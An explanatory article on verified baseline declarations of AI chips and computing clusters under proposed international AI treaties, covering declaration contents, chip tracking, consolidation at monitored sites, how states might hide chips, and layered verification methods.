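# Verified Baseline Declarations of AI Chips and Computing Clusters

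## What a baseline of AI chips would record

A baseline declaration of AI chips is a state's first account, under an international agreement, of the specialised AI processors it holds and where they are. Once inspectors have checked the account, it becomes the baseline, the inventory against which they later look for chips that have gone missing, moved or appeared. No international baseline of this kind exists as of December 2026. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would require one, but they concede that the political will for it is missing.

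People who enforce export controls already know they need a baseline. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are in a building only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about US chip export rules, that checking every data center without a baseline is "like finding a needle in a haystack".

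### From chip to data center

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers. Running the model, called inference, applies the finished numbers. Both consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and an accelerator does many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H100, which cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, is the usual reference point. Google makes its own accelerators, called TPUs.

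Engineers count a chip's arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP) and measure its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Scher and colleagues rate Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia has since released faster chips, but the H100 still serves as a common unit. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents, so an inspector can add up the capacity of different chips.

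Manufacturers mount several chips in one server. A standard H100 server holds eight, and Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72 system links 72 in a single rack. Operators then wire servers together into a cluster, a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one task. The data center is the building that contains this equipment, along with its power supply and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "cluster" for the equipment and "data center" for the facility. A declaration has to make the same distinction, because one building can house several clusters belonging to different owners.

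### Why agreements count chips

An agreement that limits AI training needs something to measure. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses, which follows from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × seconds of running × fraction of rated speed achieved

Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs. At full rated speed, a run of that size would take two years on sixteen H100s and about 14 hours on a cluster of 20,000. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, so both runs would take longer, but the gap between them would still be large. A verifier who knows how many chips a state has, and how they are connected, therefore knows a good deal about what the state could train and how fast.

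AI chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas a chip is a physical object that sits in one place at a time, and that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Electricity also leaves physical traces, but Baker and colleagues reject tracking it because it has so many other uses. Another option is to look for secret data centers, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track the chips, partly because covert buildings may be hard to spot and partly because improved methods of distributed training let many scattered sites act as one. They propose locating the chips at an initial point in time, through self-reports and physical inspection,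 and then monitoring them.

Even an accurate chip count gives inspectors an upper bound on the computation a state can perform, but it is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model will be. As algorithms improve, developers get more from the same hardware, so a stock of chips that looks harmless when a state declares it may not look harmless three years later.

### Correct and complete

This section and later calculations use an imaginary country that declares 1,000,000 chips at 50 sites, an average of 20,000 per site. Each chip is one H100-equivalent.

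Suppose that inspectors visit all 50 sites and find every chip where the country said it would be, of the right model and in working order. The declaration is then correct, meaning that everything declared is present and as described. If the country also keeps another 100,000 undeclared chips in a converted warehouse, the declaration is still correct but not complete, because completeness requires that it leave out nothing the state should have declared. The warehouse cluster would contain one in eleven of the country's chips. It would be five times the size of an average declared site and could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours at rated speed.

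An inspector checks correctness by looking for the items on the list. To check completeness, the inspector has to look for signs of unlisted chips in outside evidence, such as factory output, sales records, satellite images or informants' reports, so more effort at the 50 sites would not help.

The vocabulary of baseline declarations comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, and for two decades it concentrated in practice on material that states had declared. In 1993, two years after it uncovered a hidden programme in Iraq, the agency began a reform meant to let it verify "not only the correctness but also the completeness" of what a state declares, according to its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022). The glossary applies the word "undeclared" only to material that a state had a duty to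 declare, and the same limit applies to chips. If an agreement covers only clusters above a certain capacity, leaving out a home gaming computer does not make a declaration incomplete.

Completeness matters more at the start of an agreement than at any later time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a sequence in which most existing chips would come under control through the declarations that states make on joining; if inspectors also track every new chip from the factory onward, they need to search for hidden capacity only at entry. That is an advantage of the scheme, but it makes the agreement depend heavily on the first list, because later checks against that list would not reveal a chip that was left off it.

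### The contents of a declaration

Proposals differ on what a state should record. The draft by Scher and colleagues describes a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, identifiers and interconnections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds ownership history, declared end use and a cryptographic identifier for each chip. Baker and colleagues do not think listing individual chips is strictly necessary, though they expect a registry to make checking easier. The table combines the main entries from these proposals with others that inspectors would want to keep the list usable.

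| Field | What the state enters | What inspectors do with it later |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Address, coordinates, and a plan of the rooms that hold chips | Visit the site; treat covered chips found anywhere else as undeclared |
| Owner | The company or agency that holds title | Compare holdings with manufacturers' sales records |
| Operator | The organisation that runs the machines | Ask it for access and for explanations of discrepancies |
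| Chip model | Maker and exact model | Convert counts into H100-equivalents; notice substitutions |
| Count | Number of chips of each model in each room | Compare with a physical count |
| Identity | Serial number, cryptographic identity, or both | Pick particular chips and ask to see them |
| Network layout | Rack map, links between servers, and their bandwidth | Notice when an operator joins small clusters into a large one |
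| Power capacity | Megawatts that the site can supply and cool | Ask about capacity that the declared chips do not explain |
| Storage and transit | Spare and broken chips; shipments with departure and arrival dates | Follow shipments to their destination; confirm that stored chips stay idle |
| Cut-off date | The single moment to which all entries refer | Add later arrivals and subtract later departures |

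Each chip's identifier is the most important entry in a baseline. If the baseline recorded only the number of chips at each site, an operator could remove a chip from one site and replace it with one borrowed from another, and the totals would still match on the day of each visit. Identifiers let inspectors check for particular chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), by Mauricio Baker, describes a procedure in which inspectors choose a random sample of the identifiers reported at a facility, the operator gives them access to those chips, and the inspectors check that each one is there.

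A serial number printed on a label doesn't prove which chip the inspector is looking at, because the label can be copied. A cryptographic identity is a secret key stored inside the chip, so it isn't copied with the label. The chip uses the key to answer a challenge from the inspector, a procedure called attestation. It must be switched on to do this, so the inspector has to rely on the printed number for spares in storage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) also considers adding a physical identifier to every chip during production, but leaves open how to do that cheaply without damaging the chip.

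Owner and operator need separate entries because the company that buys chips often places them in someone else's building, sometimes in another country. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes each state answerable for the clusters within its jurisdiction. Comprehensive nuclear agreements also cover activities under a state's control anywhere in the world. If a chip agreement copied that wording, two states might declare the same cluster, one as host and one as owner, and inspectors would need both fields to remove the duplicate. Neither field identifies the customer who rents the chips over the internet. That information belongs in a declaration of use, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate and more sensitive document because it would deal with models, data and code.

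Power capacity provides a rough check on the chip count. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, an average site in the imaginary country would need about 20 megawatts, and all 50 sites together about 1,000. If a site declares 20,000 chips but has 60 megawatts of supply and cooling, inspectors cannot tell from power capacity alone whether it is waiting for an expansion, hosts other kinds of computer, or holds chips that the state left out. The ratio also changes with the hardware, because newer chips do more computing per watt, so inspectors have to consider power capacity together with the chip model.

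Chips outside running clusters are easy to forget and convenient to hide. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* sketches a system in which data-center chips are allowed only in production plants, data centers, storage, facilities that destroy chips, or time-limited transit between them. Facilities could also have to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them, since otherwise an operator could claim that a chip an inspector asks for has just left. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. Without such a rule, a state could remove a chip from the count by calling it defective.

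A shared cut-off date prevents accidental counting errors. Suppose site B compiles its list on Monday, site A compiles its list on Tuesday, and a truck carries 5,000 chips from A to B on Monday night. Both lists are honest, but neither includes those chips. If the truck goes from B to A instead, both lists include them. When every site uses the same agreed moment, the shipment is recorded once, under transit.

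From that moment onward the baseline works like the opening balance of an account:

expected stock = baseline + chips received − chips sent abroad − chips certified as destroyed

If the imaginary country receives 60,000 chips in the first year, sends 15,000 abroad and destroys 5,000, inspectors should find 1,040,000. If they find only 1,034,000, the country has to explain the 6,000 missing chips, which inspectors can pick out by their identifiers. The 100,000 chips in the warehouse are in neither the expected total nor the inspectors' count, so the two figures can match every year while those chips keep running.

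### Obstacles

AI chips are numerous, mobile and dual-use, which raises doubts about whether states could compile a trustworthy baseline. Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, about twenty times what the imaginary country declares. Avellar and Grunewald observe that buyers can resell exported chips, transfer them or build them into larger clusters. The same hardware serves both the AI work that an agreement restricts and much ordinary computing, and Scher and colleagues admit that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips.

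## The case for a full inventory, with chips gathered at monitored sites

Some researchers propose a full inventory to address these obstacles. It would list every cluster above a small size, and the chips in those clusters would have to be kept in facilities that inspectors monitor. Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed such plan. Two papers from the spring of 2023 had already described how to track a chip from the factory and how to catch a state that hides one.

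### A directory of owners

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for one government to check that another has not broken agreed rules on training AI models. Chips would log their own activity, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and read the logs. Inspectors would learn little from the sample if the owner could leave chips out of the pool, so the scheme needs a list of who owns each chip, which Shavit calls a chip-owner directory.

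The directory starts at the factory, where monitors count the chips that come off the line. The silicon then goes to other firms for cutting and packaging. These firms outnumber advanced factories, so someone has to secure and record each shipment, and the last recorded holder is responsible for anything that disappears. When a finished chip reaches its buyer, the directory records its unique number and the buyer's name. The entry is updated when the owner resells or damages the chip. Inspectors check the directory during their ordinary visits, because a matching serial number also shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. No single government could run this system across borders, so Shavit assigns the work to an international consortium.

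Under this scheme, owners can move their chips anywhere, provided the directory is kept up to date. Its weak point is existing chips. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit conceded that governments might be unable to locate some of them. Those chips would matter less as faster ones replaced them. Until then, the more untracked chips there were, the larger a training run would have to be for inspectors to be confident of catching it.

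### Three ways to cheat

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* takes the perspective of an inspector who expects cheating. Its appendix on chip accounts reasons that a state can have AI chips at an undeclared site only if someone made them in secret or moved them there from a declared site. A verifier who can detect both activities has therefore covered every source of hidden chips, and can still search for the chips themselves if it misses the production or the move.

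| Way to cheat | Form it could take | Proposed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret production | A declared factory under-reports its output | Instruments on the machines; records of materials bought; a continuous watch on what leaves the plant |
| Secret production | A declared factory runs extra, undeclared machines | Searches for machines; comparison of the building with its plans |
| Secret production | A state builds an undeclared factory | Satellites and other intelligence; suppliers' sales; challenge inspections |
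| Diversion | Chips leave a data center or a store | Requests to see randomly chosen chips; cameras |
| Diversion | Chips vanish on the road | Cameras in transit; random requests at declared sites |
| Diversion | An operator falsely reports destroying chips | Inspectors at the destruction; or a waiting period that leaves the chips obsolete |
| Hidden storage | A state runs an undeclared data center | Satellites; purchases of data-center equipment; challenge inspections |
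| Hidden storage | Extra chips sit among declared ones, or in a back room | Counts in server rooms; detection equipment; building plans |
| Hidden storage | Staff move chips ahead of the inspectors | Inspectors at the exits of rooms and buildings |

Mauricio Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to run many chips at undeclared sites: two against getting the chips there, two against keeping them there, and informants, who could expose any part of the attempt. The appendix, labelled "not a policy suggestion", is meant to show that inspectors could guard against such an attempt mainly with methods already tried in nuclear arms control.

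However, the division holds only for chips made after the accounts open. If a company bought a chip in 2022 and its government never declared it, nobody produced it in secret or diverted it from a declared site. Two of the five layers therefore do not apply to it, which leaves the search for hidden storage and the informants. This is a serious gap for a first declaration, because every chip that exists at that point was made before the accounts opened.

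### Who would keep the list

A register that tracks chips across borders must be run by an organization that rival states trust. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* considers a government agency the most plausible choice, but would also accept an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog. It compares the task to running existing registries for fissile material, company shares and cars.

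*ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes an independent non-profit organisation that would record the creation, sale, rental and destruction of AI chips. Manufacturers would send it the details of each new chip electronically at the time of production, and governments could consult the records to check compliance with a future treaty. The organisation would start with the imperfect identifiers that chips carry today, which would be improved later.

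A register can also drive some of the trade out of sight. eeNews Europe's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips* describes a proposal for a regularly audited registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. The proposal's backers warned of a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". A non-profit could do little about this, because it has no right to enter a warehouse and depends on what buyers and sellers tell it.

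### Article V: locate, list and gather

Scher and colleagues make the register part of a treaty with inspectors. The United States and China would join first and other states later. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification under an Executive Council, in which each founding member would have a veto. Article V, on existing chips, covers any set of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, whether in one place or closely networked. Scher and colleagues consider this threshold low enough to make prohibited training impractical and high enough to spare hobbyists.

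Once the treaty takes effect, each state has 120 days to locate these clusters, list them, move them into facilities it has declared to the technical body, and file its register. It then files an updated register at least every 90 days. During the first 120 days, inspectors work alongside the domestic authorities. They visit sites, compare documents with stock, accompany officials when chips move, and can ask for a record of everyone who has held a chip.

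The facilities have to be practical for inspectors. The draft suggests, for example, that a team should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours. If a state spreads its chips over too many sites to monitor, the technical body can tell it to merge sites. States should also try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. According to the commentary, though, separating them may cause more trouble than it saves, because operators commonly house the two together.

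From then on, a state must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international, and wait for the technical body to approve it. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the state can move chips first and report it as soon as practicable. Owners may destroy chips only under supervision, and they need permission to salvage or resell components, because parts from scrapped hardware could keep an unmonitored cluster running.

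Smaller sets of chips can stay where they are. Their owners must not network them into a larger cluster or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring, and a state must not split up a large cluster to bring it under the limit. States must also make reasonable efforts to track chip sales, to notice when someone assembles a new cluster from loose chips.

The authors describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise, but the authors themselves have not revised them so far. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the authors work, restates the limit of 16, the duty to consolidate, and the oversight of transfers and destruction. The 2026 conference version of the paper keeps the same limit and refers readers to the original for the treaty text, so the deadlines of November 2025 still stand.

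### Finding the chips already sold

Shavit was willing to let old chips become less important over time, but Scher and colleagues are not, because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Suppose the imaginary country hides its 100,000 chips and then expands its declared stock to 5 million. The hidden share falls from 9% to 2%, but the hidden chips can still do as much training as before. Scher and colleagues also reject voluntary registration, because each of the two powers would assume that the other was holding chips back.

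Their appendix on locating chips separates two jobs. A government has to find the clusters on its own territory, including those it never knew about, and other governments have to check that it has looked properly and has not hidden any of its own. The first job is easier because a government can use its legal powers. It can order every owner to report, read the sales records of chip and server makers, interview the technicians who build data centers, and pose as a buyer to catch smugglers. It can also offer to buy chips. Foreign verifiers have to rely on satellite images, electricity data, informants, and spot checks of the sales records. The authors expect those records to help uncover even secret state projects, which probably bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point.

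The search starts with the largest clusters and moves to smaller ones. Before the treaty takes effect, states should be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. On the first day, domestic and international teams go to every site above 10,000 to make sure nobody removes chips, while the machines keep running. By day 10, the authorities should be monitoring all clusters above 1,000. Meanwhile, foreign verifiers look into places with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, in case a state has converted one to house chips. By day 100, monitoring extends to clusters above 100, and clusters of fewer than 1,000 are being moved to secured facilities, with international inspectors accompanying the major transfers. Clusters between 16 and 100 take until the second year.

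This schedule conflicts with the treaty's deadline. Article V gives states 120 days to locate and gather every covered cluster, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest ones. Owners should have reported all their clusters by day 100, so the register could be ready on time, but for small clusters it would rely on owners' unverified reports for many more months. Those clusters probably hold a modest number of chips. The authors assume, based on a distribution fitted to data on existing AI supercomputers, that a few large sites hold most of the chips. On that assumption, the authorities would register most chips within days, even though most clusters would take far longer.

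Concealment by the state itself is a harder problem. The paper concedes that a government could undermine its own round-up, and it relies on national intelligence and challenge inspections to counter this. But a challenge inspection needs the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, which includes both the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, and these are the two states whose hidden chips would matter most.

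### What gathering adds

A register could in principle track chips wherever they are, as Shavit proposed, so gathering them at monitored sites needs a separate justification. One reason to do it is that inspectors would have fewer places to visit. If the imaginary country's million chips were in clusters of 100, inspectors would have 10,000 places to visit, and someone could move a chip from one to another between visits. With the chips at 50 sites, inspectors could count them once, keep cameras and staff in place, and then check what goes in and out. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so 50 would not be an unusual number of sites to monitor.

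Gathering chips at monitored sites also reduces what an inspector has to prove. Suppose a team finds 500 H100s in the basement of an office building. If the chips only had to be listed in a directory, the team would have to trace the owner, compare serial numbers with the list and perhaps find out what the chips had been doing. With a gathering requirement, the discovery is enough to prove a violation once the 120 days are over, because a cluster of that size is not allowed outside a declared facility. This makes leads from informants or satellite images easier to act on, although it doesn't generate new ones.

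The authors also favor gathering chips because inspectors cannot yet rely on remote reports from them. A chip's owner may decline to install the necessary software or may tamper with the hardware, so inspectors need physical access. The authors think that chips secure enough to withstand a determined state might take two to five years to develop, with further time to produce them or refit old ones. After that, gathering might no longer be necessary. For now, they see it as the only workable method short of destroying the existing stock. Gathered chips would also be easier to disable if a state broke the agreement and raced to train a forbidden model.

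All this would be futile if new chips kept leaving the factories undeclared. Supporters think they can prevent that because production is so concentrated. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. Article VI of the draft would have inspectors monitor chips from fabrication through packaging and assembly until they arrive in a declared cluster. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The hidden stock could then only shrink, because nobody could replace old chips in secret when they failed.

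China complicates the argument because it is building its own supply chain. The authors acknowledge this and still judge monitoring feasible. As a founding member, China would have to open its factories to the technical body. But foreign verifiers checking past output would depend much more on Chinese records than on those of Nvidia or TSMC.

### Approaching the treaty in stages

Two rivals are unlikely to go from today's secrecy to a full inventory in 120 days. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical scenario in which they get there in stages. The two countries begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, and each starts to track the hardware on its own territory and makes limited declarations about it. They then exchange confidential annual disclosures covering their most consequential AI systems, the hardware these run on, and the locations and capacities of data centers. They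 also notify each other before large training runs, while other countries begin to report voluntarily how many large data centers they have. The two countries do not negotiate on consolidation and factory monitoring until the third stage, when they also jointly test the inspection methods. The treaty itself comes in the fourth stage. MIRI gave a shorter version of this path in 2026 and added that a crisis or a near miss could speed it up.

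The nuclear record gives this some support. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. International inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Early disclosures would also make the baseline easier to check, because by the time a state filed its first binding register, the other side would have several years of its earlier figures. A state that planned to hide a data center in year five would have to start leaving it out in year two.

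A gradual approach takes time, and Scher and colleagues themselves warn that chips keep spreading while governments wait. They thought secret state-run facilities were unlikely to exist on a large scale in 2025, but warn that these may appear as governments come to see AI as a strategic weapon.

### Cost and disruption

Owners could object to admitting foreign inspectors, waiting two weeks or more to move a rack, and in some cases giving up their own machine rooms. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their plan, along with the risk that inspections leak sensitive information.

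The paper answers that most computing would continue much as before. The treaty does not transfer ownership to governments. Large data centers would stay where they are, and their owners could keep running existing AI models there under monitoring. Owners of small clusters would have to send their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. The paper does not consider this especially onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. Governments could buy the chips outright or attract owners with subsidised electricity. In the United States, the Constitution would require compensation for private property taken for public use. For military and intelligence sites, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners.

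Inspections need not be expensive, at least for large sites. Mauricio Baker compared a chip regime with the IAEA, which carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates at the time put the number of large data centers worldwide at between 100 and 1,000, and only some of those held advanced AI chips. Even with 2.5 billion chips in circulation, more than a hundred times the present stock of frontier AI chips, inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 a year, compared with the IAEA's yearly total of roughly 165,000 seals and other items. Baker concluded that the direct costs would be lower than the IAEA's or of a similar order, meaning less than ten times as large.

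That calculation assumed that a serious violation would take at least 10,000 chips for a year. Article V applies from just over 16 chips, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The estimate is good evidence that inspectors could afford to watch the large data centers, but weak evidence of what it would cost to find every laboratory, startup and trading firm with three servers. Finding those small clusters is the part of the plan that needs the most police work.

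The authors argue that monitored sites would let people keep using their chips, whereas a state that fears superintelligence will want the chips switched off or destroyed if nobody can verify what they are doing. They also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify far greater burdens than these. A government that puts the danger much lower has less reason to accept them, and it will notice how unevenly the disruption falls. The largest data centers hold most of the chips, officials can find them within days, and they can keep running in place. Officials would have to hunt down the small clusters and truck them elsewhere, though these would add comparatively little to the count.

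## The case for starting with the largest sites

If small clusters take the most police work and add little to the count, a first baseline could leave them out. On this view, a useful baseline only has to cover the largest clusters, provided the chips it misses are too few to matter. Scher and colleagues also begin with the largest clusters, but they continue the search down to clusters of 16 H100-equivalents. Supporters of a partial baseline would stop at much larger clusters.

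Baker and colleagues have worked out this approach in the most detail. They limit verification to AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. They say the threshold could rise to hundreds of thousands of chips, because developers of the most advanced models were already close to that scale in early 2025. Few organisations would be affected because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, a small number of companies hold most of the computing power. Checking smaller users could extend inspections to consumer hardware. It would also require more precise methods, because inspectors work with random samples and estimates, and small violations are hard to distinguish from sampling and estimation errors.

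### How much certainty is enough

Arms control negotiators have long accepted verification that falls short of certainty. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress, explains that in the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration found this too lenient and asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser violations. It expected the Soviet Union to break minor provisions even without a military gain, and thought that ignoring these violations would be politically damaging. In practice the two standards were much alike. When Paul Nitze, a US arms control adviser, defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in the Senate, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence"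 that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force unnoticed.

Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, concludes that adequacy is the only standard that can keep an inspection system working. If inspectors give every discrepancy the same weight, ambiguities and suspicions accumulate, and the treaty loses the confidence that inspections should build. But the standard doesn't settle political disputes. Three US administrations reported excellent compliance with the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, but the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

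Whether verification is adequate for chips depends on how much hidden computing would be dangerous and how long it would have to run. If a hidden cluster would take six months to complete a dangerous training run, other states have up to six months to discover it. If the cluster is six times as large, they have about one month.

The share of chips covered is a poor guide to whether a baseline is adequate. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that even if a foolproof system covered 80% of a state's AI hardware, how much others should worry about the remaining 20% would depend on the political reasons for the agreement. Suppose the imaginary country's 20 largest sites hold 800,000 of its million declared chips, and the baseline covers only those sites. The other 200,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half at rated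 speed, so this baseline would be useless for enforcing the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. It might be adequate for an agreement about training runs that occupy 500,000 chips for four months, because the other 200,000 chips would need ten months for such a run, which leaves others more time to notice.

### Four tasks and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. At declared clusters, inspectors check that the chips did the work the owner reports, that this work followed the rules, and that nobody used the same chips for something else. For the fourth task, they test whether the baseline is complete by looking for large clusters the state has left out, whether in a back room of a known data center or at a separate site.

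A cheater has to defeat only one of the four tasks and will pick the easiest, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part.

Small violations can also add up. Suppose that 20,000 secretly used chips would be dangerous, and that the smallest violation inspectors can reliably detect is 20,000 chips at declared sites or 20,000 elsewhere. A state could secretly use 12,000 chips at its declared sites and another 12,000 in a warehouse, for a total of 24,000, while staying below both limits. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, so that inspectors can detect violations smaller than the dangerous number. If inspectors can reliably detect 10,000 chips in either place, a state that stays below both limits secretly uses fewer than 20,000 in total.

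They then describe six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could complete all four tasks without the other layers.

| Layer | How it works | How it could deal with hidden clusters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Chips refuse to run forbidden work | Owners may have to replace insecure chips |
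| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | Verifiers also track chips from factory to destruction | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Physical sensors | Separate devices measure power use and similar signals | Sealed servers refuse to run forbidden work | Readings give only a rough estimate of computing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get protected ways to report violations, perhaps with rewards | Builders, suppliers or technicians report a site | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
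| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | Inconsistent answers expose a site | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies find a site without the host's help | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a supplement to the six, because a state could put a data center underground or under water, or disguise it as another kind of facility.

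The three technical layers would contribute less to a first baseline than to later checks, because sealed servers, self-restricting chips and factory tracking are easiest to apply to hardware that has not yet been made. Baker and colleagues admit that existing chips would be a challenge, though verifiers might trace many of them after the fact. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, offers a way to collect evidence of what declared clusters compute, but explicitly excludes undeclared ones. At the start of an agreement, the search for hidden clusters would therefore depend largely on sales records and on people who might disclose what they know.

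### How independent methods compound

Suppose that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies would each expose a hidden cluster half the time. If the three succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of detecting a hidden cluster, the state would get caught seven times in eight. Six such methods would miss the cluster only once in 64 attempts. A risk of this size could deter a state from trying. According to Woolf, deterrence depends on whether the expected benefits of a violation outweigh its drawbacks, including the expense of concealment and the consequences of discovery.

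The calculation fails if the methods share a blind spot. Suppose that in a quarter of cases the state employs a small, loyal and closely watched team, and that all three methods then fail together. In the other cases each method succeeds two times in three, so each still works half the time overall. The chance that all three miss the cluster is now:

1/4 + 3/4 × (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3) = 5/18, or about 28%

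This is more than double the earlier figure, and adding more methods with the same weakness could never bring it below 25%. Even that limit assumes the state chooses the size of its team without considering inspectors. If it knows about the blind spot, it will use a small team every time.

The one-half in this example is only an assumption. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three personnel-based layers would be, and they worry about small teams. They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, which suggests that a secret project would be hard to keep quiet. But they expected automation to reduce the number of people needed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), report that AI is now superhuman at many aspects of software development, so programmers are becoming less useful as potential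 witnesses. A state would still need people to build, supply and maintain the data center, and these people are the most likely to know where it is.

Physical methods can share blind spots too. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare overlapping methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. For example, satellites may miss an underground data center, but its electricity use could reveal it. But one evasion they list, putting a data center inside a power plant, could hide its electricity use. This would probably also defeat heat-sensing satellites, because a power plant already gives off plenty of heat.

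Layers can also strengthen one another. A state that builds a data center under water to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of doing so, and then trust that company's staff. Tampering with security features in chips also takes specialists, who may talk. Baker and colleagues therefore expect the personnel-based layers to catch some attempts to defeat the technical ones.

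### What could be ready first

Wasil and colleagues consider how soon verifiers could use ten available methods, which they sort by the cooperation each requires. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need access. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need an agreement on hardware. Harack and colleagues also consider how soon methods could be used, but pay more attention to equipment that operators could attach to existing clusters.

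| Method | Wasil and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and other personnel methods | Governments already use whistleblowers in other fields | Comparatively quick to set up, but less suitable as the main support of an agreement |
| Satellites, customs and financial records | Already in use for related purposes | Outside observation can reveal the broad shape of a state's computing and power infrastructure |
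| Data center inspections | Expertise exists, but inspectors need standards to apply | Well-established methods can confirm which hardware is in a building |
| Energy monitoring | Tools exist, with little work on linking readings to AI training | Total power use can indicate how much computing a site does |
| Devices attached to clusters | Not treated as a separate method | Perhaps several months of focused work |
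| Features built into chips | Need substantial further research | Some existing features are useful now; new ones would take several years to spread |

The two papers largely agree that governments could begin with people, records and outside observation, then add inspections, and wait longest for new chips. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about hardware, partly because some recent chips can already run computations in a protected mode that hides the data but proves which program ran. They also think engineers could build external monitoring devices without the most advanced factories. They estimate that designing, building and deploying these devices would take several months, but leave open how hard it would be to install them across whole networks. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, Cankaya sketches a monitoring system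 that operators could retrofit, and invites specialists to point out its mistakes.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. A baseline requires less, because inspectors only have to establish which chips are where. According to Harack and colleagues, an operator who wants to prove what hardware a building contains already has ample tools to do so. Inspections would be intensive at first. Later, inspectors could return when the operator changes equipment, when another state raises a suspicion, or at random. Large declared sites could therefore enter a baseline well before verifiers can monitor their computations.

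### The company version

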